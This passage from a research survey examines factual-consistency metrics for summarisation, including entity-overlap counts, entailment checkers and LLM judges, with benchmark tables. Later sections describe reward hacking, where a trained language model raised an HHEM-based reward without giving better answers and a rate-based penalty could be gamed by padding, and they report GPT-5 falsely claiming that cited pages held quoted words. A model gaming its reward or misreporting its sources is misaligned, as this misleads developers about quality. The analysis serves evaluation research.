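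Some checkers are models trained directly to judge whether a source supports a claim. AlignScore's developers trained it on 4.7 million examples from 15 datasets, and MiniCheck's trained it on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. *PrefixNLI* (2025) shows the usual way to apply MiniCheck, which is to check each summary sentence against the whole source and report the share of sentences judged supported.

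The last approach is to give a general language model the source, the summary and an instruction to judge whether one supports the other.

### An entity check on six datasets

Laban and colleagues tested several measures, including a plain entity check called NER Overlap. It uses spaCy to find certain types of entity in the summary (such as people, places and organisations) and detects any that are missing from the article. The table gives its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, where guessing scores 50%).

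| Dataset | Summaries of | NER Overlap | Entailment, whole article | SummaC-ZS | SummaC-Conv | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | CNN/DailyMail | 53.0 | 57.6 | 70.4 | 64.7 | 62.6 |
| XSumFaith | XSum | 63.3 | 57.5 | 58.4 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| Polytope | CNN/DailyMail | 52.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 70.3 |
| FactCC | CNN/DailyMail | 55.0 | 61.3 | 83.8 | 89.5 | 66.6 |
| SummEval | CNN/DailyMail | 56.8 | 66.6 | 78.7 | 81.7 | 72.5 |
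| FRANK | both | 60.9 | 63.6 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 82.1 |
| **Average** | | **56.8** | **61.3** | **72.1** | **74.4** | **69.4** |

NER Overlap had the lowest average of the eight measures in the study. On XSumFaith, which consists of the summaries from the 2020 human study, it came second.

The reason is that systems trained on XSum's highly abstractive references often add names, and a search finds many of these additions. Systems trained on CNN/DailyMail mostly copy, so a count could catch at most about one in six of BART's incorrect summaries there. Even if it flagged none of the correct ones, its balanced accuracy would be at most about 58%. The four CNN/DailyMail results, 52% to 57%, are just below this limit.

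The check ranked second on XSumFaith because most of the other measures did badly too, and its result was still weak. Its balanced accuracy of 63.3% means that it flagged inconsistent summaries only 27 percentage points more often than consistent ones. The FRANK figure may also overstate how well the check works. FRANK mixes both datasets, and XSum summaries are more often wrong and more likely to contain new names, so a check can score better just by flagging XSum summaries.

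The result is compatible with the 93% accuracy that Cao and colleagues found for an overlap check on XSum. They scored individual entities, whereas a whole summary counts as inconsistent if it contains even one unsupported phrase of any kind.

#### Later tests of similar checks

Kamoi and colleagues used a broader check, which flags any noun, name, number, adjective or pronoun that is not in the article. They tested how well it found the wrong parts of a summary, compared with two question-answering measures, QuestEval and QAFactEval, on three sets of BART and PEGASUS summaries. This simple check did better on all three sets, although the question-answering measures were sometimes better at judging whole summaries. About a quarter of the wrong words were outside names and noun phrases, so neither question-answering measure could have generated questions about them.

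*TRUE* (2022) compares 12 measures on 11 datasets. It doesn't include an entity count, but it does include a simple measure of shared words. One dataset, PAWS, contains sentences with their words swapped, such as one that exchanges a band's producer and its drummer. On a scale where guessing scores 50, the shared-word measure scored 51 on PAWS, while the best entailment and question-answering measures scored 86 to 90. An entity count should do no better than the shared-word measure there, because the swapped sentence has the same names. On BEGIN, a set of dialogue responses, the shared-word measure scored 86 and beat the entailment models, because the unsupported responses had much less wording in common with their sources.

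*An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (Mahapatra and Garain, 2024) also uses NER Overlap, alongside SummaC-Conv, to compare 12 language models that generate text from tables and other structured data. Both measures ranked the two Llama 2 models above the other ten on all five datasets, but on three datasets they disagreed about which Llama 2 model was better. Agreement between measures is weaker evidence than agreement with human judgements, and both measures compared the generated text with reference texts, which contain details that the data lack.

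### The Entity Hallucination Index on SummEval

Katwe and colleagues tested their entity index, EHI, on SummEval, a set of expert-rated summaries that they also used to test their quantity index. CHI combines their entity, relation and quantity indices. The first three columns of the table give rank correlations between the 16 systems' average scores and average ratings, and the last gives correlations across the individual summaries.

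| Measure | Consistency, by system | Relevance, by system | Average of all four ratings, by system | Consistency, by summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHI | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.058 |
| CHI | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.084 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.55 | not reported |
| ROUGE-L | −0.10 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.139 |
| MiniCheck | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.380 |

The correlations with the average rating, which Katwe and colleagues emphasise, are not evidence about faithfulness. Three of the four ratings (coherence, fluency and relevance) do not measure whether the article supports the summary, so a fluent summary of the right events can have a high average despite a false name. ROUGE-2 has almost the same system-level correlations as EHI, even though it does not use the source. Both metrics compare the output with a reference summary and so favour summaries that select the same content as the reference,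 which is closer to relevance than to faithfulness.

The correlation with consistency is the relevant one, but 16 systems are too few to measure it well. The 95% interval for EHI's correlation of 0.15 runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, and the interval for MiniCheck's 0.35 runs from about −0.2 to 0.7. Most summaries also have full marks for consistency, so only a minority help separate the systems. Seven of the 16 systems had a perfect MiniCheck score, so MiniCheck cannot rank those seven against each other. The system-level figures therefore cannot show which measure ranks systems better by faithfulness.

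The results for individual summaries are more informative, partly because chance matters much less with 1,600 data points. MiniCheck reached 0.38 despite the same ceiling, so the ceiling cannot be the main reason for EHI's 0.058. That score is lower than ROUGE-L's and too weak to help anyone decide which summaries to check.

The comparison has two problems. The paper lists MiniCheck among the measures it did not recompute, yet reports scores and running times for it, so it is unclear where those figures came from. EHI also isn't a pure count of entities missing from the source, and its formula has other faults. In SummaC's results on SummEval, which avoid both problems, the entity check also scored lower, with 56.8% against 81.7% for SummaC-Conv.

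### Surface features and hard cases

More complex measures may owe part of their success to the same surface cues that an entity count uses. To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network to predict human labels from six simple features:

- word pairs shared with the source
- the share of the summary's entities that appear in the source
- similarity between sentence vectors
- the share of new words
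- the share of new sentences
- how much shorter the summary is than the source

The second feature is precision-source. The network was trained on one group of datasets and tested on others. On summaries of documents, it roughly matched QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval, another trained checker, and it beat all three on summaries of dialogues. AlignScore, MiniCheck and a GPT judge outperformed the network. Because the network combines its features, the result does not show how much the entities contribute.

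Ramprasad and Wallace also used the surface features to sort the test cases into easy, medium and hard. Every measure, including the best, did worse on the hard cases. A high average on a benchmark can therefore come largely from cases that need little understanding of the text. An entity count is likely to do especially badly on the hard cases, since they include false summaries that reuse names from the source.

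Some of the drop may come from wrong human labels. *TRUE* examined 80 examples that its three best measures all got wrong, and judged the human label to be wrong in 35 of them. In a random sample, it found 10 wrong labels in 100.

A second test used false summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits. A good measure should score the corrected version higher. Scores rose most clearly with AlignScore, MiniCheck and the GPT judge, while QuestEval's average score did not change. Most measures' scores also rose when the researchers left the error in place and added an irrelevant sentence from the source. A novel-entity rate has the same fault. If one of a summary's three names is invented and the added sentence contains two more names from the source, the rate falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

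Some trained checkers were even easier to manipulate. MiniCheck gave a score of 0.005 to the claim that water has "structural memory". Adding the meaningless fragment "The document discusses" raised the score to 0.49. The fragment would not change an entity count, because it contains no entities.

### Judges that use outside knowledge

The GPT judge was harder to manipulate in this way. But when Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT models sources that contradicted what the models had learned in training, the judgements sometimes followed the training instead of the source. The paper describes this as frequent, although the rate it measured for GPT-4o-mini rose only from 0.2% to about 3%.

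Other work suggests that model judges do rely on their own knowledge, but does not establish how large the problem is. Qi and colleagues sometimes saw it when GPT-4o judged summaries with true additions. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge when grading answers to questions and, after tests with GPT-5.2, warns that stronger models may make the problem worse. That warning may not fully apply to summaries, because checking a summary is a different task from grading an answer against a short reference.

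This mistake cannot happen with an entity count, which flags Mr Juncker's first name whether or not the name is correct. That is an advantage when checking what the source supports.

### The best current checkers

The main public comparison uses LLM-AggreFact, whose test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) list the leading systems as of 15 November 2026 and add their own, which combines answers from three commercial models. The table also includes an open-weight model from 2025, whose scores come from *HalluGuard* (2025). All scores are balanced accuracy.

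| Checker | All 11 datasets | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 75.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 75.7 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.6 | 69.1 | 76.3 |

Nimble, Clef and Jev are decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The top scores differ too little to matter, because the 95% interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.5 to 80.5. GauntletScore has a larger lead on CNN/DailyMail, but that result is based on only 57 unsupported claims and has an interval from 69.8 to 83.0. Hobbs and Hinson also own the company that sells GauntletScore.

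Even the best checkers are far from perfect, especially on summaries that mostly copy their source, though language-model judges have improved. *FIZZ* (2024) reports that ChatGPT scored only 52% to 56% on CNN/DailyMail summaries from the better systems of the time, no better than NER Overlap did on that kind of article.

Hobbs and Hinson's system has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. The rule is related to an entity count, which they did not test. It rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones, so only about a fifth of its rejections were right. But supported claims were much more common, so these were 0.47% of the supported claims and 0.45% of the unsupported ones. The wrong and right rejections therefore nearly cancel out in balanced accuracy. Matching numbers seems to add very little to a system that already has three strong models.

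The choice of judge affects the results. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), Qwen3-32B's labels differed from a human annotator's on 10% to 14% of summary sentences, depending on the benchmark, while those of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B differed on up to 29%. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added errors to texts in steps and found that the scores from plain judges generally tracked the added errors less closely than those from the other methods, which included a judge combined with an entailment model.

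Specialist text remains difficult for entailment models. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested them on summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across 51 summaries, the best entailment score correlated at only 0.30 with human ratings of faithfulness. The correlation was weakest for the rating of unsupported claims, which a novel-entity count is meant to detect. The study did not compare entailment scores with novel-entity counts, but doing so with medical NER and concept matching would be a useful test.

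### Cost, transparency and reproducibility

The count's clearest advantage is speed. Laban and colleagues timed the measures on one graphics processor in 2021. The last column gives their times scaled to a million summaries.

| Measure | Summaries per minute | Time for a million |
|---|---|---|
| NER Overlap | 55,900 | 18 minutes |
| SummaC-Conv | 433 | 38 hours |
| QuestEval | 22.7 | 31 days |

Katwe and colleagues report 7.6 seconds per document for MiniCheck on an ordinary processor, and $0.15 per document for a GPT-4 judge. At that price, a million summaries would cost $150,000. GPT-4 is an old model, so the price is only a rough guide. For a few hundred summaries, neither the time nor the price is a good reason to choose the weaker measure.

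A count is also easy to check by hand. SummaC-ZS is nearly as easy to check, since each score can be traced to a pair of sentences. A judge can write an explanation, but someone still has to check whether it is right. GauntletScore stores the answers and source passages behind each verdict, but its prompts, rules and the identities of its three models are secret.

Hosted models pose another problem because a provider can change or retire them. Hobbs and Hinson acknowledge that an exact rerun of their test may become impossible, and that outsiders cannot run the system. Open-weight checkers avoid this problem, as does an entity count if the researchers publish the NER version and matching rules.

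Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, surveyed 110 papers from two 2023 conferences. They found that 66% of the papers at one conference and 57% at the other left out implementation details for their metrics. The papers gave no reason for choosing a metric in 77% of the cases where they used one.

A count and a checker can be used together. *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) added simple features, such as text length and shared words, to a detector built on two entailment models. The detector's F1 score on summaries rose from 0.755 to 0.768. The paper did not test an entity count, but a similar small gain is plausible, mainly for systems that still invent names. A summary with no novel entities would still need the slower check.

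## When systems copy entities or are trained to lower the rate

Researchers use novel-entity counts to improve summarisers as well as to evaluate them. They remove unsupported names from training data, choose the candidate summary with the fewest novel entities, or reward a model for avoiding them. These methods usually lower the rate, but they can do so without making summaries more faithful, because the rate does not capture every kind of error. A lower rate is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness for these systems than for systems not designed to reduce it.

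### Cleaning the training data

A summariser learns from its reference summaries how often to mention names that are not in the article. Nan and colleagues calculated precision-source for the references themselves, then deleted any reference sentence in the training data that contained a name with no match in the article. XSum's summaries have only one sentence, so for that dataset they had to discard the whole article-summary pair.

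| Dataset | Precision-source of test references | Training pairs, before and after filtering | BART's precision-source, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 96.6% | 287,112 → 286,791 | 99.4% → 99.9% |
| Newsroom | 90.5% | 922,500 → 855,975 | 97.0% → 98.0% |
| XSum | 79.3% | 203,540 → 135,155 | 93.6% → 98.2% |

On XSum, filtering removed a third of the training pairs and cut BART's pooled novel-name rate from 6.4% to 1.8%. ROUGE-1 barely changed, falling from 45.6 to 45.4.

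The published figures suggest that BART lowered its novel-entity rate mostly by dropping names that weren't in the article, rather than by simply naming fewer things. Precision-target and recall-target have the same numerator, so dividing recall by precision gives the number of names in the output relative to the references. Before filtering, BART wrote about 110 names for every 100 in the XSum references, and seven of the 110 were novel. After filtering, it wrote about 103, of which two were novel. The number of names that matched the references fell by only about 1%. Recall-target fell slightly on all three datasets (from 80.1% to 79.4% on XSum, averaged per summary), although the paper lists it among the measures that filtering generally improves.

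#### Testing on filtered articles

Nan and colleagues also filtered the test set, so that a system would not score higher on precision-target by inventing a name that happens to be in the reference.

Filtering removes the articles where a system is most likely to invent something, such as a story that never gives its subject's full name, but people who use a summariser cannot remove those articles. The safest approach is to report precision-source on both the filtered and unfiltered sets, and precision-target only on the filtered set.

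Filtering can also teach a model to name fewer entities. Xiao and Carenini, who match names more strictly, kept only 42,481 of 204,017 XSum training pairs. The references they kept averaged 1.9 entities, down from 2.7 before filtering. For arXiv papers, the average fell from 6.0 to 2.3. A summary with many entities is more likely to contain at least one that fails to match, so a strict filter mostly keeps summaries with few entities.

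Zhang and colleagues avoid discarding data. They sort the training pairs into bins by precision-source and put a code for the bin at the start of each article. The model learns which kind of summary goes with each code, and at test time every article gets the code for the highest bin.

#### Generating the names first

Nan and colleagues also trained BART to list the important names before writing the summary, a method they call JAENS (Join sAlient ENtity and Summary generation). The training target is the list of names in the reference, followed by a separator and the reference. For the Leeds hospital trial, the model might first generate "Leeds General Infirmary" and "Amara Osei", and could then refer back to both while writing its sentence.

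Combined with filtering, JAENS raised precision-source on XSum from 98.2% to 99.0%, but ROUGE-1 fell from 45.4 to 43.4. The names it chose matched the references no better than with filtering alone. On CNN/DailyMail, where precision-source was already 99.9%, precision-target and recall-target both rose by one to two percentage points. JAENS therefore seems more useful for choosing names than for preventing invented ones. The method does not force the model to list only names from the article, or to keep to its list when it writes the summary.

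### Choosing the candidate with the lowest rate

Selection works on an already trained summariser. Akani and colleagues had BART generate 77 candidate summaries of each article. They kept the candidates with the lowest novel-entity rate (NEHR) and from these chose the one to which BART assigned the highest probability. HERMAN similarly re-ranks summaries by their quantities, but uses a trained classifier instead of a count. The table gives the results on XSum.

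| Summary chosen | ROUGE-1 | NEHR | Summaries with at least one novel entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART's normal output | 45.3 | 27.7% | 52.5% |
| Most probable of the 77 candidates | 40.3 | 31.1% | 61.2% |
| Candidate with the best entailment score | 40.9 | 27.1% | 55.0% |
| Lowest NEHR, then most probable | 40.2 | 6.9% | 21.5% |

ROUGE-1 fell by five points compared with BART's normal output. The most probable candidate scored almost as badly, so nearly all the loss came from choosing among the 77 candidates by probability rather than from NEHR. ROUGE on XSum also falls when a summary leaves out names that the journalist added, so some loss would be expected even if the summaries became more faithful.

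For about a fifth of the XSum articles, all 77 candidates contained a novel entity. Generating more candidates might help with some of these, but a model trained on XSum's references adds details so often that selection alone cannot solve the problem. On CNN/DailyMail, only 0.035% of summaries, about four in the whole test set, still contained a novel entity after selection.

The fall in NEHR is not independent evidence of success, because the lowest of 77 values is bound to be low. Selection also favours candidates whose NEHR is too low because the NER software overlooks an invented name or a loose rule matches it to someone with the same surname.

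Akani and colleagues therefore had two annotators check the summaries of ten XSum articles. After they settled their disagreements, the average share of entities used correctly was 49% for BART's normal output and 62% with selection. With two or three entities per summary, the difference is about three entities across all ten summaries. Before the discussion, one annotator's figures were 49% for normal output and 60% with selection, while the other's were 61% for both. Their agreement was only 0.38 (kappa), partly because the sports stories required outside knowledge.

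After selection, 38% of the entities were still wrong, far more than the average NEHR of 7%. If the ten articles were typical, most of the remaining errors involved entities that had a match in the source article.

### Using entities as a reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce text that scores well. Cao and colleagues used a version that learns from the reference summaries instead of the model's own attempts. Their detector, EntFA, labelled every entity in the XSum training references as true or untrue. Each token of an untrue entity received a fixed penalty, and every other token received a reward equal to the probability that an ordinarily trained model gave it. The model could therefore learn from a reference without imitating its untrue entities.

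| Training method | ROUGE-1 | Novel entities (% ENFS) | New word pairs | FEQA | DAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.1 | 42.0% | 74.5% | 25.9 | 34.6 |
| EntFA, penalty of 2 | 44.6 | 37.2% | 74.9% | 26.5 | 37.3 |
| EntFA, penalty of 4 | 43.0 | 32.8% | 74.1% | 27.3 | 40.8 |
| Simpler detector | 43.2 | 38.2% | 75.9% | 24.2 | 31.3 |

With the larger penalty, the share of novel entities fell by nine percentage points. The share of new word pairs stayed about the same, so the drop did not come from copying more of the article. Scores also improved on FEQA, which uses question answering, and DAE, which checks grammatical links between words.

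EntFA classified 17.2% of entities as untrue after ordinary training and 7.5% after training with the larger penalty. This is weaker evidence, because the model was trained to score well on the same detector. The reward does not penalise true additions, so the training did not aim for a novel-entity rate of zero. The estimated share of true additions rose slightly, from 21.4% to 22.4% of entities.

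The last row of the table shows the results of training with a simpler detector, which flags an entity if it is missing from the article and a language model gives it a higher probability without the article than with it. This training lowered the novel-entity rate by almost four points, but the FEQA and DAE scores both got worse, so a lower rate may not mean more faithful summaries. The worse scores are not conclusive, because on XSum FEQA and DAE have correlations of only 0.02 and 0.04 with human judgements. Human ratings of the trained models' summaries would be much better evidence.

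#### Padding the denominator

Using the rate itself as the reward is riskier, because a model can lower it by adding many true statements of little value and leaving the errors in place. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which presents a medical language model, describes this problem for a penalty that divides the number of hallucinated claims by the number of all claims. Its solution weights each claim by how much it contributes, and adjusts the strength of the penalty to how well the answer does its main job.

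A novel-entity rate falls whenever a summary adds names from the source, so a model trained to lower the rate could do so by adding such names without removing any novel ones. Penalising the number of novel entities instead of their share removes this incentive, but it encourages the model to name fewer things.

Training on a composite score may still reward invented entities. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) describes a BART model for summarising meetings that Katwe and colleagues trained with their Entity Hallucination Index as the reward. If they used the formula they published for the index in 2026, the model could sometimes receive a slightly higher reward for adding an invented entity than for adding a genuine one that the reference leaves out.

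Measures that check whole statements can also be gamed during training. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) reports training with a reward from HHEM, Vectara's model for checking a summary against its source. The developers had to add further penalties when the LLM learned to raise its reward without giving better answers.

### Mechanisms that copy from the source

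A different approach is to build copying into the summariser. An ordinary summariser chooses each word from a fixed vocabulary. A pointer-style mechanism can also take a word directly from the source, which helps with rare names. At each step, the model calculates a number g between 0 and 1 and combines two probabilities:

P(word) = g × P(word from vocabulary) + (1 − g) × (attention on that word in the source)

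Attention is a set of weights, adding up to 1, that shows which source words the model is drawing on. Suppose g is 0.3, "Osei" has a probability of 0.001 from the vocabulary, and 80% of the attention is on "Osei" in the article. The combined probability is 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.56, so the model will probably output a name that it would almost never produce from its vocabulary alone.

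PtGen, one of the systems in the 2020 human study, could copy words from the source one at a time. It had the fewest extrinsic hallucinations but the most intrinsic ones. A model that copies this way can still join one person's first name to another's surname, or give a correct name the wrong role.

#### SpanCopy

Xiao and Carenini's SpanCopy copies whole entities, which prevents mixed names within a copied span. NER software first finds the entities in the source. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and every source entity. A copy gate, c, sets the balance between the two lists:

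probabilities = softmax[(1 − c) × vocabulary scores, c × entity scores]

Softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. If "Leeds General Infirmary" has the highest probability, the model inserts all three words at once. SpanCopy encourages copying, but the model can still build an invented name from the vocabulary.

Xiao and Carenini added SpanCopy to PEGASUS and tested it on news and scientific papers. The table shows their results converted to novel-entity rates. For the filtered columns, they trained and tested the models on articles whose reference summaries had no novel entities.

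| Dataset | Full: PEGASUS | Full: with SpanCopy | Filtered: PEGASUS | Filtered: with SpanCopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 10.1% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| XSum | 58.8% | 58.1% | 22.7% | 15.7% |
| PubMed | 33.0% | 31.1% | 26.4% | 26.3% |
| arXiv | 47.3% | 43.1% | 31.9% | 27.9% |

On the full XSum dataset, SpanCopy barely changed the novel-entity rate. Most entities in XSum's reference summaries have no match in the article under the SpanCopy paper's matching rule, so the model often had nothing to copy during training. On filtered data, SpanCopy lowered the rate by seven percentage points. A copy mechanism is therefore most useful when the entities in the training summaries come from the source.

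Some of the improvement on CNN/DailyMail may have come from including fewer entities. Recall-target fell from 46.9% to 43.2% while precision-target rose from 42.3% to 43.9%, which suggests that the summaries contained about 10% fewer entities. In one example, PEGASUS summarised an article about Americans stranded in Yemen and mentioned the CNN reporter Ivan Watson, whom the article does not name. SpanCopy's summary left Watson out and reported only that Americans were trapped and that the US considered an evacuation too dangerous. This omission improved the summary, but the averages do not show how many others did.

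Xiao and Carenini also tried adding a component that predicts which source entities belong in the summary. On the full datasets, it lowered the novel-entity rate further only on XSum, and on PubMed the rate was slightly higher than without any copying. They suggest that the component makes the model focus too much on source entities, including unimportant ones.

### Tasks that require exact copying

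Quotations and extracted text should be verbatim, so an exact search tests them directly. Any span missing from the source, ignoring differences in punctuation and capitalisation, is an error.

*SEER*, the benchmark for finding emotional passages, tested 14 open models this way. When models had to list the passages in a single sentence, the highest rates of missing spans were 16.3% for Phi4-mini, 15.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.3% for Llama 3.2 3B. Rates were 5% or less in another version of the task, where models repeated the whole text and put markers around the passages. But *SEER* ran that version only on models with at least 14 billion parameters, so the lower rates may reflect size more than format.

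A model can copy text exactly and still choose the wrong passage. In the marking task with five-sentence texts, Llama 3.3 70B marked a single emotional word, such as "disgust", instead of the correct whole phrase in 54% of the cases that contained such a word. The exact search counts the single word as correct because it appears in the text.

#### Quotations as evidence

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could support medical answers with exact quotations. They asked 14 models 222 questions, gave them extracts from four clinical guidelines, and told them to attach a quotation to every claim. A program checked the quotations, allowing for formatting differences and marked omissions. The share that passed ranged from 66.2% for GPT-4.1-mini to 100% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

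A language model then judged whether the quotations supported the claims. Claude Opus 5 had a verbatim quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. One answer recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The quotation supported the drug and the dose but did not mention when to start.

Most of these gaps arose because Claude quoted too little, not because it invented claims. When the researchers searched the guideline sections that Claude had read, they found full support for more of the claims, which raised the total to 85.1%. A strict exact-match test would have missed these gaps because the quotations matched the source exactly.

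Legal quotations can be tested in the same way. *GRACE* (2026) sorts the quotations in answers about Canadian law into verbatim ones, reformatted ones that a program can still trace to the statute, and unsupported ones. With the statute available, the small legal model CLeAR-4B and the general model Qwen3-4B had similar verbatim rates, but CLeAR-4B gave an average of 1.8 quotations per answer and Qwen3-4B only 0.3. The verbatim rate alone does not measure this difference. Both models produced many more unsupported quotations when they answered without the statute.

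An exact text search can catch errors that a strong language model misses. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 could recognise legal citations that pointed to the wrong page. In some of the difficult cases that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the passage quoted its authority word for word. In 92% of these, the quoted words were not on the cited page, so a text search would have found the mismatch. GPT-5 sometimes even stated that the page contained the quoted words.

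#### Rewarding exact extraction

*EAGER* (2026) uses exact matching as part of the reward for a model that extracts events from text. For each event, the model returns a trigger (the word that signals the event) and arguments such as the people and places involved. This part of the reward is the average of the share of triggers and the share of arguments that appear verbatim in the text.

If the model finds no events, the reward is zero. But it could still earn full marks for this part of the reward by copying one irrelevant trigger and one irrelevant argument, so other parts have to check whether the event is right.

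### How the rate can fall without better faithfulness

The summary of the Leeds trial had three names, and one of them ("NHS") was novel, so its names-only rate was one third. The table shows several ways to lower that rate without making the summary more reliable.

| Change | Effect on the rate | What exposes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every name with a description, such as "a doctor" | No names remain, so the rate is undefined or counted as zero | Entities per summary, and the number of summaries without any |
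| Keep only "Leeds" | Falls to 0% | Recall-target |
| Add three more names from the article | Falls to 1/6 | Novel entities per summary, alongside the rate |
| Copy the article's first sentence | Falls to 0% | The share of new word pairs |
| Drop "NHS" but credit the trial to the wrong doctor in the article | Falls to 0% | A human check of all entities, including matched ones |

#### Vaguer text and fewer entities

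Nan and colleagues give an example where filtering made a summary vaguer. BART originally described an interview with "Wales midfielder Becky Lawrence" about being a player-manager at Melbourne City. After filtering, it wrote a first-person quotation about a great few weeks as a player-manager and heading home to Wales. This removed the suspect name, but readers can no longer tell who is speaking. In the coffee example, by contrast, removing the places helped. The filtered model wrote that the desire to drink coffee may be encoded in our DNA, which is closer to the reference summary than the original comparison of countries. An entity count shows that a model has become less specific, but not whether the details it dropped were worth keeping.

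Recall-target shows whether a summary names the entities a human writer considered important. In *GUMsley*, the summariser CTRLSum had perfect precision on how-to guides because every entity it mentioned was also in the human-written summaries. Its recall was only 0.057, equivalent to mentioning two entities out of 35. Across all 12 genres, CTRLSum had higher precision than GPT-4 (0.66 against 0.47) but much lower recall (0.21 against 0.56). Ranking the two by precision alone would put CTRLSum first, even though it left out most of the important entities.

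On datasets such as XSum, some names in the reference summary are not in the article. A faithful system omits these names, which lowers its recall-target score. It is better to calculate recall using only the reference names that have a match in the article.

#### More copying

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Srivastava, Bhat and Pedanekar (2023) compared three summarisers on CNN/DailyMail. They split the test set into four equal groups, and the table shows their results averaged over those groups.

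| Summaries | Novel-entity rate | Three-word sequences copied from the article |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 1.5% | 77% |
| BRIO | 4.6% | 49% |
| PEGASUS | 5.5% | 64% |
| Human references | 11.5% | 25% |

BART had the lowest novel-entity rate and copied the most, while the human references had the highest rate and copied the least. Copying does not fully explain the differences in rate, since PEGASUS copied more than BRIO but had a slightly higher rate. Still, BART's low rate may come more from reusing the article's wording than from being better at rewriting it faithfully.

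The extreme case is a program that outputs the first three sentences of the article. Because it only copies, its novel-entity rate should be zero, apart from software errors. Katwe and colleagues include it as a baseline and still class its summaries as low quality.

More copying can be an improvement. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, found that responses in the RAGTruth dataset with more copied text tended to have fewer unfaithful statements. They then trained a model to prefer answers that embed passages from the source. Copying a full sentence, unlike copying only the names, preserves the relations between its entities. In a legal or medical answer, that may be worth some loss of fluency. If the task is to condense and rewrite, reports should give the share of new word pairs beside the novel-entity rate, so that readers can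 see whether the system is still rewriting.

#### Human checks

None of these figures shows when a summary puts a correct name in the wrong role, so someone has to read a sample of the summaries. Annotators should check matched entities as well as novel ones, without knowing which system wrote each summary. Ten articles are too few, because a study would need about 225 entities from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase like the one Akani and colleagues found, from 49% to 62% of entities used correctly. That is roughly 100 XSum summaries per system, and more if errors within a summary tend to occur together.
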